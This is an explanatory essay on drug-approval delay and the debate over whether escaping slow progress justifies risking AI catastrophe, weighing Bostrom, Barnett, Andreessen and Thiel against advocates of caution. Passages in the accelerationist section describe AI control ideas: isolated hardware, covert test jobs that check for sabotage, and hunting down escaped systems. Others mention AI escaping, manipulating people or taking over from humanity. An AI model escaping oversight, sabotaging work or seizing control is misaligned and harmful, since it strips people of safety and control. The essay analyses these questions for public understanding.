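# Regulatory Over-Caution, Technological Progress and the Risk of Catastrophe

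## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

In most countries a company may not sell a new medicine until a public body has examined the evidence for it. In the United States that body is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Other American agencies license nuclear reactors or review the environmental effects of large building projects. These controls prevent harm, but they also cause regulatory delay, which is the time that requirements for evidence, review or permission add before people may use a useful technology. Economists and physicians have argued for decades over whether delays in approving drugs cause more deaths than they prevent. More recently the debate has extended to advanced artificial intelligence. Some people argue that AI could overcome regulatory delay, and that this would justify the risk of the same AI causing a catastrophe.

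### An argument in five steps

Its holders seldom set the reasoning out in full. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Regulation delays useful technology, medicines above all.
2. People die during the delay whom the technology would have saved.
3. Governments will not loosen the rules, or will not do so in time to matter.
4. Advanced AI could deliver the benefits anyway, by finding cures far faster or by getting round the institutions that hold them up.
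5. Society should therefore accept the risk that comes with advanced AI, including some risk of catastrophe.

The first four steps are claims about how the world works or will work. The last is a value judgement that also needs a premise about how much risk a given number of lives can justify.

"Advanced AI" here usually means superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest (quoted in Menezes, 2016, *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*). Such a system would outdo the best people in fields as different as virology, contract law and military planning, so a program that only beats every human at chess does not qualify. "Catastrophe" means an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's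 future prospects. That includes a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a terrible war from which civilisation recovered.

People who would take the gamble accept all five steps, though they do not all blame the same institution. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion of *AI 11 in search of a moat*, had dropped out of medical school convinced that hospitals do not even try to practise medicine that works. The commenter, who did not mention the drug agency, thought the only remedy was to replace everyone, which powerful enough AI systems would make possible. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches nearly the same conclusion without the steps about regulation. He starts from disease and ageing, which would go on killing people under even the best-run agency, and compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a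 dangerous operation.

People who think extinction outweighs any harm from delay can agree that approval is slow, that patients die because of it, that reform is hopeless and that AI would cure diseases, and still reject the fifth step. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom discusses Bostrom's paper and calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

Would-be reformers reject the argument earlier, at its third step. They agree that over-cautious rules kill people but think the rules can be changed. Many add that a dangerous measure is justified only as a last resort, when safer ones have failed or clearly would fail. *Who regulates the regulators?*, an essay from The Roots of Progress, a project on the history of technology, criticizes drug approval as harshly as anyone in the dispute. It concludes that society should look for other ways of managing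 risk, such as liability law. Wanting reform is compatible with thinking that extinction outweighs everything else, and the same people often give both replies.

### How the United States came to approve drugs

In the early twentieth century, American drug makers didn't need approval to sell a drug. A 1906 federal law let officials act against false labels, but only after a product was on the market. In 1937 the Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, one of the first antibiotics, without testing it for toxicity. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA sent hundreds of agents to pharmacies, doctors and patients, who recovered about 95% of what Massengill had made, as The Roots of Progress recounts.

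Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required makers to submit each new drug for review and show that it was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency did not reply within 60 days, the drug was automatically approved.

The next disaster happened mostly in Europe. A German firm began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sleeping pill and as a safe treatment for morning sickness. In 1960 the application to sell it in the United States reached Frances Kelsey, a reviewer in her first month at the FDA. Javorsky recounts in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that Kelsey knew of reports of neurological side effects in long-term users, judged that the company's data did not show the drug to be safe, and rejected the application. She kept to her decision despite dozens of visits from the American licensee and criticism from her colleagues. In 1961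 reports of severe birth defects began arriving from Europe. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children there and elsewhere, many of them born without arms or legs.

The scare led to the Kefauver–Harris Amendment of 1962, which required makers to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, not only that it was safe. It also introduced informed consent for people in trials, reporting of side effects and manufacturing standards. It lengthened the review period to 180 days and ended automatic approval.

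The thalidomide disaster helped pass the 1962 law, but the law's demand for proof of efficacy came from Senator Estes Kefauver's inquiry into drug prices, where a former industry executive remarked that some drugs on the market did not work. Kefauver's bill met opposition from his own party and the White House until he took the thalidomide story to the *Washington Post*. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide on safety grounds under the 1938 law. Both disasters were failures of safety, whereas large, long trials are needed mainly to prove efficacy. A critic can therefore oppose the 1962 law while accepting the 1938 law.

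### From the laboratory to the patient

The developer of a new drug first tests it on cells and animals in the laboratory. Before giving it to people, the developer files an application with the FDA, which has 30 days to object. An institutional review board, a panel that checks the ethics of research on human subjects, must also approve the trial. Trials then usually go through three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients who have the disease and look for early signs of benefit and common side effects. In phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. After these trials, the developer sends the whole file to the FDA, whose reviewers examine the data and decide whether to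 approve the drug.

Clinical trials of a new drug take years, while the FDA's review takes months. The agency now aims to review a standard application in ten months and a priority one in six, plus two months for a preliminary check if the compound is wholly new. Much of the disagreement over whether the agency is slow arises because one side counts from when the first volunteer enters a trial and the other from when the application arrives. Even an instant review would save patients only months. To save years, the agency would have to require fewer, smaller or shorter trials, and doctors would then know less about a drug when they began to prescribe it.

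Not all the years a drug spends in trials are regulatory delay. A careful company would run some trials even if no law required them, and part of the wait is biological. For example, a drug meant to prevent second heart attacks can't be shown to work until enough patients have had time to have them. The length of the whole process therefore doesn't show how much time regulation adds.

### Two ways of being wrong

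Reviewers have to decide before anyone can be sure how a drug will turn out, so they can go wrong in two directions.

| | The drug does more good than harm | The drug is harmful or useless |
|---|---|---|
| **The agency allows it** | Right decision | Wrongful approval: patients suffer from the drug, or rely on one that does nothing |
| **The agency refuses or delays it** | Wrongful refusal: patients suffer from a disease the drug would have treated | Right decision |

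Much of the literature calls these Type I and Type II errors, terms borrowed from statistics, but sources use the labels inconsistently. In *Drug Evaluations*, a University of California publication, a Type I error is the approval of an unsafe or ineffective drug. In Capitalism Magazine's *FDA Policies Kill* (2018), it is the rejection or delay of a good drug. A Type I error means rejecting a starting assumption that is true, so the label depends on whether one starts by assuming that the drug is bad or good. The terms "wrongful approval" and "wrongful refusal" avoid this ambiguity.

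Wrongful refusal covers more than formal rejection. A good drug that the agency approves late adds to what economists call drug lag. A good drug that no company develops because approval would cost too much is a drug loss, and the agency never receives an application for it.

For any given body of evidence, a regulator who demands stronger proof will approve fewer bad drugs but hold back more good ones. Better evidence, or quicker work on the same evidence, can reduce both errors. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an article on a website run by critics of the agency, argues that there can be too few wrongful approvals if avoiding them keeps an even larger number of useful drugs from the sick. This is hard to deny as a matter of arithmetic, and the dispute is over how the FDA actually balances the two errors.

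### Why the blame falls on one side

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* uses an imaginary boy called Tommy to argue that regulators will tend to refuse new drugs. If a newly approved drug makes Tommy gravely ill, television crews film him in hospital, and when he dies reporters interview his parents. The company and the officials who approved the drug get the blame. If Tommy instead dies of a disease that a drug still awaiting approval would have cured, his parents, and quite possibly his doctor, will never learn that the drug existed.

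The difference affects how mistakes come to light. A bad drug on the market causes injuries, complaints, lawsuits and medical inquiries, which tend to get it withdrawn. The mistake of keeping a good drug off the market is harder to notice, because the only result is more deaths of the kind that were already happening.

Officials have described what this does to their work. Henry Miller, who was at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, led the team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but would not sign, saying, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller presents the episode as typical, though it is one man's recollection and he became a prominent critic of the agency. *FDA's Dr. Nos*,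 published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that wrongful refusals rarely make the news and that drug manufacturers, who might complain, hesitate to antagonise anyone.

In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that when the FDA fails to approve a good drug, people die and lie "buried in an invisible graveyard". The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, uses the same image for heart patients who died while the FDA held back new beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, because the new drugs had caused cancer in animals. An older beta blocker was already on sale for other conditions, but the agency did not approve one for heart attack survivors until 1981.

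Defenders of the agency concede much of this. Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wants an FDA-like body for AI but grants that federal regulators have no incentive to take risks. AIDS patients were one exception, because they were organised and vocal enough to make the FDA answer for drugs it was withholding. The people saved by a correct refusal are also just as anonymous as those killed by a wrongful one, since no American can know that they were born unharmed because Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide. But Kelsey received a medal from President Kennedy for that refusal, and it is hard to think of a reviewer who won similar recognition for approving a drug quickly.

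All this is a reason to expect regulators to be too cautious, but it does not show whether they are, or by how much. No death certificate lists a missing drug as the cause, so researchers can only estimate how many people have died for lack of one.

### Whose lives count

Even an exact count would not settle what to weigh it against. Bostrom distinguishes two standards that moral philosophers apply. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, matter. If a catastrophe killed everyone alive today, the loss on this view would be only those eight billion or so lives. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people matter too, so the loss would also include every generation that would otherwise have followed.

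The choice matters a great deal to the fifth step of the argument. If only people now alive count, the same people are at risk either way, since they may die of disease while waiting for AI or die because AI goes wrong. If future generations also count, extinction becomes far worse, but a few decades of slow medical progress do not. Bostrom argues only from the person-affecting view. In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that finding the best timeline all things considered would require weighing other important factors. In what appears to be his own reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion, he says he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, though it might form part of a more plausible view.

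The impersonal and person-affecting views can each favour either speed or delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considers the total risk of existential catastrophe, which is the main concern on the impersonal view. Delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. It also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, that a superintelligence might remove. By this reasoning, delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI accounts for a large share of it and to increase the total risk if AI accounts for a small share. The person-affecting view can also favour waiting, because people alive today would be the first to die if AI went wrong. The case for waiting is stronger for a healthy twenty-year-old, who has more years to lose, than for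 a patient with months to live.

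## The case for accepting a risk of catastrophe to escape slow progress

People who would accept some risk of catastrophe for faster progress have different reasons. Some have given up on reforming the institutions that obstruct progress. Others think that civilisation has stalled and needs AI to restart it, or that slowing AI kills people however good the institutions are. Many self-described accelerationists, who want faster AI development, make more than one of these arguments. The arguments differ in how much they depend on regulation being bad, and the people who make them disagree about whether the risk is serious.

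### Despair of reform

The former medical student who wanted to replace the staff of every hospital was replying, in 2023, to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz had remarked that not all accelerationists are people who see everything else as strangled already and so want to roll the dice. The commenter more or less owned up to being one of those people, and asked how the trend towards more restriction could ever reverse if humans had only their own intelligence and weak AI to work with. The comment promises two reasons for accelerating and then gives three, with others scattered around them. Put in order, the premises are these:

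1. Rules tighten and do not loosen, a claim often called the regulatory ratchet. The case for a new rule sounds more convincing than the case for dropping an old one, and the people who argue for rules usually have higher status than their opponents and protect their own jobs by winning.
2. Medicine as humans now practise it will not produce a treatment for ageing before a baby born today has died. Unless something changes, everyone now alive will die.
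3. AI escapes the ratchet. Rivals are racing one another, and researchers under one set of laws can easily reproduce what another set forbids.
4. With powerful enough AI systems, one could start one's own hospital and practise medicine that works.
5. Humans could keep such systems under control.
6. For someone who will be dead either way, a future of machines that hold humanity's writings and DNA is no worse than a future of descendants who have turned themselves into cyborgs.

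Mowshowitz rejected the first premise, citing the progress housing reformers have made. The second premise is a forecast that extends to about the end of the century, because a baby born in a rich country in 2023 can expect to live that long. The commenter supports this forecast mainly by describing what medical school was like.

The third needs explaining, because a government that can hold up a drug can presumably hold up an AI system. Gerald Monroe, who argues along similar lines on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good efficiently, suggests a mechanism. A society loses little by neglecting a technology if the payoff is small and late and one mistake wipes it out. Monroe includes human medicine, genetic engineering and nuclear power among such technologies. AI, by contrast, seems to him to return more than its cost within a year. A country with few scruples about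 AI would grow richer, spend the profits on more hardware and research, and own a growing share of the world's assets until its competitors dropped their scruples too. Monroe calls this a ratchet as well, though it moves towards fewer restrictions. He expects an international pause to fail for the same reason. Each government would claim to comply but would never inspect its own secret laboratories.

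The first four premises explain why someone might want superintelligence. Whether it would be safe to build depends on the fifth, which has nothing to do with bureaucracy. The commenter thinks that extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns on real problems, so a superintelligence would have a smaller advantage over humans than people fear. Developers could also, in the commenter's view, build narrow systems that deal only with the task at hand and have too little information about the people and computers around them to manipulate or hack them. The commenter also argues that computing power was so scarce in 2023 that a superintelligence existing then would have needed several decades to get enough hardware to challenge humanity. Another participant replied that even a "slow" transition usually means one lasting about a year, and that the commenter needed to justify such an unusual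 opinion.

Monroe also thinks control is feasible. He would keep the hardware for advanced AI in known locations, with plans of every power source and network link on file, and cut the largest research systems off from outside networks. Before giving a model one real job, its operators would give it thousands of test jobs that it could not tell from the real one, and check each for sabotage. If a system escaped anyway, more reliable systems would hunt it down. This should work if superintelligence needs something like 10,000 top-end chips, because few computers could then run an escaped system. Monroe admits that the hardware estimate could be wrong, but he objects that predictions of ruin rest on efficiency gains that may be impossible.

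He compares the decision to a bone-marrow replacement. By his figures, the procedure sometimes kills 66% of patients, but all of them die without it, so a rational patient accepts. This is clearly right for a patient who is about to die. Everyone will die eventually, but most people are not about to. Suppose a person with 40 years left considers a treatment that kills 66% of patients at once. The survivors would have to live another 118 years on average (40 divided by 0.34) for the treatment to break even in expected years of life. Someone who thinks AI will abolish ageing may expect far more than 118 years, and could still accept. But the argument then depends on how long the survivors would live, and much less on the certainty of death.

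The sixth premise has the same flaw. Everyone now alive may be dead by 2150 whether or not AI goes wrong, but a child whom AI kills at twelve loses about seventy years of life. Even people who don't care what happens after they die have reason to care when they die.

### Stagnation

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, is concerned about slow progress in far more than medicine. He explained his view in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, which the blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) quotes at length. Thiel says that change kept accelerating between 1750 and 1970, as ships, trains, cars and aircraft all got faster, ending with Concorde and the Apollo missions. In his view, progress then slowed in most fields but did not quite stop. He sees computing as the exception, with AI as its latest and largest product. Thiel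 recalls debating this between 2012 and 2014 with Eric Schmidt of Google, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who all thought things were going well. He believes they have all since moved somewhat towards his view.

Thiel says progress slowed because people ran out of ideas, because institutions decayed and became averse to risk, and because some people worried, legitimately in his view, that faster progress was leading to environmental or nuclear disaster. Risk-averse institutions are therefore only part of his explanation, and drug regulators would be only some of those institutions.

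Thiel mainly adds the claim that stagnation is dangerous too. He defines the middle class as people who expect their children to do better than they did, and thinks a society "unravels" when that expectation collapses, because its institutions depend on growth. If he is right, the alternative to AI is not a safe continuation of life as it is. But societies have recovered from collapse before. To compare this danger with extinction, one would need some reason to think that stagnation leads to nuclear war, permanent tyranny or something equally final, and some idea of how likely that is.

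Thiel's enthusiasm for AI itself is limited. "If all we have is A.I., I will take it," he told Douthat, after saying that he would also like missions to Mars and cures for dementia, and that it was a little unhealthy to depend on one technology. He granted that AI has dangers. His rough guess was that AI is about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, which may have added 1% a year to economic growth for 10 or 15 years. An extra percentage point of growth for that long would leave an economy 10 to 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. That would be an excellent result for an ordinary technology, but a poor reason to gamble with human survival. An AI no more powerful than the internet would probably not threaten human survival, though. Thiel's estimate is therefore a reason to accept AI with ordinary risks, but justifying a risk of catastrophe would require a much more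 powerful AI than he expects.

He is not sure that a shortage of intelligence is the problem. He says there have been plenty of clever people, and progress stalled for other reasons. Dementia may have no cure, or perhaps progress needs eccentrics who try crazy experiments, and an AI with conventional opinions would not supply them. The blog's author similarly argues that the seventeenth century had many brilliant people but no radios because the ideas radio depends on did not exist yet.

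Thiel has also argued that fear of catastrophe is dangerous because frightened people may accept an oppressive world government that promises safety. Andreessen made a more concrete version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay published by his investment firm, a16z. He argued that anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open-source software, so stopping it would take a government that watched every computer in the world and seized graphics chips by force. If he is right, a ban on AI could lead to permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

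But this is an argument against stopping all AI everywhere. A rule that covered only the largest systems would require much less surveillance, because such systems run in big data centres, which are hard to hide. Monroe's proposal to keep advanced AI in registered locations assumes that governments can carry out at least this much surveillance.

### Delay as killing

Andreessen (2023) returned to the subject that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom a forbidden AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Many accelerationists have repeated this claim. In January 2026 his firm reposted a podcast on the essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

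Andreessen attacks bureaucracy at length in the manifesto, and also attacks the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that society should hold back a new technology until someone has shown it to be safe. His claim about murder does not depend on either attack. His examples of deaths that AI could prevent are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and a faster FDA would do nothing about car crashes or friendly fire.

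Andreessen denies that there is any risk of AI exterminating humanity, so he does not ask anyone to accept that risk either. In the a16z essay he calls the idea a "category error". He argues that AI is code that people own and control and that evolution has not given it a drive to survive, so it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He adds that people who fear this outcome have never said what evidence would prove them wrong.

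The point about goals is weaker than it looks, because a chess program is not alive either, yet it finds its way to checkmate against strong resistance. The usual worry is that a system will pursue a badly chosen objective with similar skill, which would not require it to be alive or to hate anyone. Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he mentions bioweapons. He relies on existing criminal law and the defensive use of AI to deal with these dangers. His greatest fear is that China will win the AI race.

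If the risk really is nil, Andreessen's view that delay causes deaths for no benefit is easy to understand. Fortune (2023) replied to the manifesto by asking about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. The second question is less damaging to Andreessen than the first, because a pause on the most powerful general systems could delay cures even though nobody intended it to. That will happen if the best medical research comes to depend on general-purpose AI, but not necessarily if specialised tools can find the cures.

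Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes a more careful case. Like Thiel and Andreessen, he has a financial interest in AI. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calls AI's benefits "commensurate with the downside potential of existential risks". He has in mind benefits such as a cure for ageing.

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence, Barnett wrote that a pause would probably do "grave harm" to billions of living people, including the forum's readers and their parents, by delaying medical progress.

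Another participant objected to the word "harm". A person who gets cancer from a factory's emissions can sue the factory, but nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before discovering the cure, or an agency for refusing that scientist a grant. The scientist and the agency failed to prevent the patient's death, but they didn't cause it. The distinction matters because people generally demand a stronger justification for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to prevent a harm. The objector was willing to say that heavy regulation has a "cost" in human lives, and noted that Bostrom himself writes of costs.

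Barnett answered that a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient has harmed the patient. He argued that a government likewise harms patients when it forcibly stops companies from speeding up medical research, whereas a scientist who retires has only declined to contribute.

The objector did not think force could be what matters. A surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone, and someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not the patients whom the scientist's discoveries might have saved. Barnett thought this was beside the point, because he was concerned with whether the deaths were a harm worth preventing, regardless of who could be sued for them. The objector eventually agreed that a person who dies suffers a harm, but still blamed the disease for it.

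Barnett's comparison works best for drugs that already exist. A regulator who forbids a willing company to sell a working drug to a willing patient is quite like the gunman. The comparison works less well for a cure that nobody has discovered, since nobody can say when it would have come or whom it would have saved. For both kinds of drug, it also leaves out any risk to other people, because the surgeon's operation endangers only the patient. If the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital, many people would want somebody to stop it, and how many would depend on how likely those deaths were.

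When another participant pointed out that Barnett's position assumes the risks are not high, Barnett replied that he would "freely admit" that his case depends in large part on the risk being low. He also rejects the view that the interests of future generations would rule out acceleration even at a low risk.

Barnett's shortform page suggests another reason why he worries less than his critics. He would see value in satisfying an advanced AI's preferences even if he strongly disagreed with its values, and he doubts that human nature is kind enough to make a future under human control clearly better. Someone who shares these views will think less is lost if AIs take over. But that would not help the people alive today, whom Barnett wants to save from disease, if the takeover killed them.

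### What the complaint about regulators adds

If Congress fixed drug approval tomorrow, so that no good drug waited longer than necessary, Andreessen and Barnett could still make almost the same arguments. They oppose regulation of AI, and people would still be dying of diseases that AI might cure. Thiel would lose one example of a timid institution. The former medical student would lose more of the argument but could still blame hospitals and researchers for having no plan to defeat ageing. Only those who want AI purely as a way round the drug regulator would have no argument left.

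For someone who does believe that regulators are hopeless, the belief removes an alternative to the gamble. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Count only people now alive, and give the lives they can expect with neither reform nor advanced AI a value of 1. Let R be what reform would add, and G what AI would add if it went well. In a catastrophe the value falls to 0. If the chance of catastrophe is p, AI is the better choice when

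(1 − p)(1 + G) > 1 + R,

which is the same as p < (G − R) / (1 + G).

Suppose AI would double the value, so that G is 1. If reform is hopeless, R is 0 and the gamble is worth taking at any risk of catastrophe below 50%. If reform alone would add 0.8, the gamble is worth taking only below 10%. Despair of reform therefore makes a much larger risk acceptable, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is. With these invented figures, whether reform is possible changes the answer only when the risk is between 10% and 50%. The calculation leaves out the option of reforming now and building superintelligence later, when it may be safer.

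*Ninety-five theses on AI*, a list of short claims posted on LessWrong, points out that a person can be an accelerationist about housing, transport and healthcare and still be concerned about the risks of future AI. Despair of institutions can even be a reason to reject the gamble. If regulators are as immovable as the commenter believes, they will hold up a drug designed by an AI like any other. An AI could get past them against their will only if it could evade or overrule a government, and a system that powerful is hardly the narrow, easily contained tool that the commenter has in mind. Monroe's safeguards have a similar problem. Registered hardware and isolated laboratories amount to regulation, and he expects the governments that would have to enforce it to cheat on a pause.

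## The case that the risk of extinction outweighs the cost of delay

People can want AI slowed down and still accept that delay could do serious harm. Soon after the first calls for a moratorium on AI development, a critic on Twitter asked supporters to think of patients who would be dead by Christmas. One writer who favoured slowing down agreed with almost all of the case for speed. About 150,000 people die every day, and good enough medicine could in principle prevent nearly all of those deaths. Five million families a year lose a child under five. If AI systems could match the best biomedical researchers, the world would go from tens of thousands of such researchers to hundreds of millions, and a cure for cancer that might have come in 2200 could come within years. The writer's grandparents were in their nineties, and faster AI was perhaps their best chance of living more than a few years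 longer. The writer still wanted to slow down, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high.

This position depends on the delay being useful. The writer was optimistic that people would work out how to build such systems safely if they had much more time. If they learned nothing, just as many people would die because of the delay, and the systems would be no safer. The position also needs a reason why a chance of catastrophe should outweigh so many certain deaths. The best-known reason is the size of the future that a catastrophe would destroy.

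### Ten million years for one percentage point

The argument from the size of the future begins as an argument for haste. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates what humanity loses by delaying its spread into space. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If a life lasts about a century, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom's other estimate, for minds running on computers, is far larger. A star might power 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷, so the loss across the supercluster would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

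Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though these numbers seem to imply that they should pursue speed almost regardless of what they sacrifice. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

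Bostrom does not show the sum, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the future would last T years, each worth about the same. A delay of D years loses D/T of its value, and one percentage point less risk gains 1% of its value. The two balance when

D = T / 100.

If humanity's future would last one billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years, and a longer future would justify a longer delay. This assumes that survival is otherwise likely. If it is doubtful, each year of delay loses less expected value, so an even longer delay would be acceptable. By the same reasoning, a more realistic delay of ten years, which is one hundred-millionth of a billion years, would be justified by a cut in risk of one millionth of a percentage point.

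The figure is therefore sound if future lives count as much as present ones and delay lowers the risk. If a pause let a less careful developer take the lead and raised the risk by even a millionth of a percentage point, the same calculation would show that the pause was a mistake. With stakes this large, whether a delay makes catastrophe more or less likely matters far more than how long it lasts.

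The "astronomical waste" in Bostrom's title is what humanity loses by expanding late, the smaller of the two losses. The EA Forum's reference page *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers usually use the phrase for what humanity would lose if expansion failed.

### Machines as heirs

Barnett accepts this reasoning for asteroids but denies that it carries over to AI. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to build a civilisation, but he argued in 2025 that an AI that killed or displaced humanity would still exist afterwards and might fill the galaxies with minds whose lives are worth living. A utilitarian who gives no special weight to any species should therefore care little whether humans or machines inherit the long future. Barnett suspects that people who cite the long future as a reason for delay really want to preserve the human species as such, which utilitarianism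 does not require.

He grants that human extinction would be a disaster for whoever was alive at the time. But every generation dies and leaves the world to successors, and he thinks it isn't obvious that machine successors would be much worse than human ones.

Bostrom's 2003 wording gives Barnett some support. He described a catastrophe that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently curtail its potential. If an AI built on Earth counts as life, its survival would mean that Earth-originating intelligent life had survived.

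Barnett's critics replied that nobody knows whether AI systems would have experiences. If they had none, a galaxy full of them would contain nothing that a utilitarian values. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation might be worth far less than a human one or far more, so people should suspend judgement. The critics also argued that children share their parents' genes and culture, and so much of what their parents care about, while an AI probably would not. Barnett answered that the AIs people build will not be arbitrary minds, because their developers will train them on human data.

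Suspending judgement helps Barnett less than it seems to. Suppose a machine civilisation would on average be worth 99% as much as a human one. A catastrophe would then destroy only 1% of the future's value, but reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 100,000 years. Barnett can leave the long future out of the comparison only if the two civilisations have equal expected value, or if the uncertainty is so deep that nobody can guess which is worth more. People know from experience that human lives can be worth living, which nobody knows about machines. This favours humans, though machines might still have much better lives than ours.

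In 2026 Barnett raised a different objection, that people rarely reason from the distant future when making other decisions. This is true, but a finance minister who ignores a pension reform's effects a million years from now loses nothing, because those effects can't be predicted. Extinction is unusual because it is easy to predict that there would still be no people a million years later. It is much harder to predict whether a given pause would prevent extinction.

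It also helps Barnett's case that few people live by a principle that would give up ten years of medical progress to lower the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, so a policy based on it will not persuade many. One person who argued with Barnett, and who thought the risk from AI was serious, also distrusted utilitarianism in extreme cases. This person preferred to start from the ordinary belief that human extinction would be very bad, which does not depend on an estimate of the number of stars.

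### If only people now alive count

Bostrom never claimed that his conclusion holds on every moral view. On the person-affecting view, the trillions of people not yet born do not count, and extinction is bad only for the people whose lives it shortens or spoils. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the implications of this view depend on how long those people could otherwise have lived.

If nobody now alive will live long enough to enjoy a civilisation among the stars, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each person. Bostrom thought this loss comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. But science might stop ageing within the lifetimes of people now alive, and he thought it unwarranted to put the chance of that below 1%. Existing people would then have far more to lose, both from extinction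 and from dying of old age just before science could prevent it. They would have to weigh these two dangers, and he expected this to lead them to favour faster technological progress.

The paper that advocates of caution so often cite therefore already contained an early version of Bostrom's 2026 argument for an early launch. Haggstrom finds it very unlike Bostrom that the newer paper considers only living people. He also objects that Bostrom has left the impersonal analysis for later work, which may never appear if superintelligence destroys everything first. Meanwhile, Haggstrom argues, Bostrom can disown any reckless policy as a mere result of the calculation. That is a reasonable worry about how a policymaker might use the paper, but it does not show that the calculation is wrong.

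Even if future generations are not counted, human extinction would kill eight billion people. Bostrom now counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other misfortunes. At that rate, it would take almost 130 years for as many people to die, and a catastrophe would kill children along with the very old. In reply, Barnett estimates that a ten-year pause would lead to about 680 million deaths if AI would otherwise have prevented every death. Whether a pause would save more lives than it loses depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction.

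Extinction, unlike delay, also rules out any later recovery. When a regulator holds up a good drug for five years, patients die in that time, but the drug still arrives, later patients benefit, and somebody can work out what went wrong. After extinction, nobody remains to receive the cure or learn from the mistake. A society that waits can still build superintelligence later, but the decision to build it may be irreversible. This is a reason to wait even if only the interests of people alive today matter, and it is strongest while researchers are learning quickly.

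The argument assumes that the delay is temporary. If rules only ever tighten, as believers in the regulatory ratchet hold, a pause could become a permanent ban, and the loss from delay would be permanent too.

### Asking the passengers

When a drug comes late, the people who die are already ill, but an AI catastrophe would also kill healthy people who had never agreed to the experiment. Haggstrom (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse to save five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

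The taxi example is a little unfair, because none of the passengers is dying. If one were bleeding to death, saving five minutes might well be worth a 1% risk. A closer comparison is an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing, bound for a place where nobody falls ill or goes hungry. The taxi driver asked the passengers first, and some people would choose to board the aeroplane, but with AI everyone has to board, including those who would rather stay at home.

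The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can at least refuse the operation. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not demand unanimity, which he admits would amount to a ban.

A majority vote would not mean that everyone had accepted the risk, because the minority would die too. But no one has asked the terminally ill whether they consent to a moratorium either. Both policies impose a danger of death on people who had no say. Whether they are equally bad depends on whether a government that delays a cure harms patients or merely fails to save them, which is the question on which Barnett and his opponent disagreed. Someone who thinks that delay is harm will find the appeal to consent much weaker.

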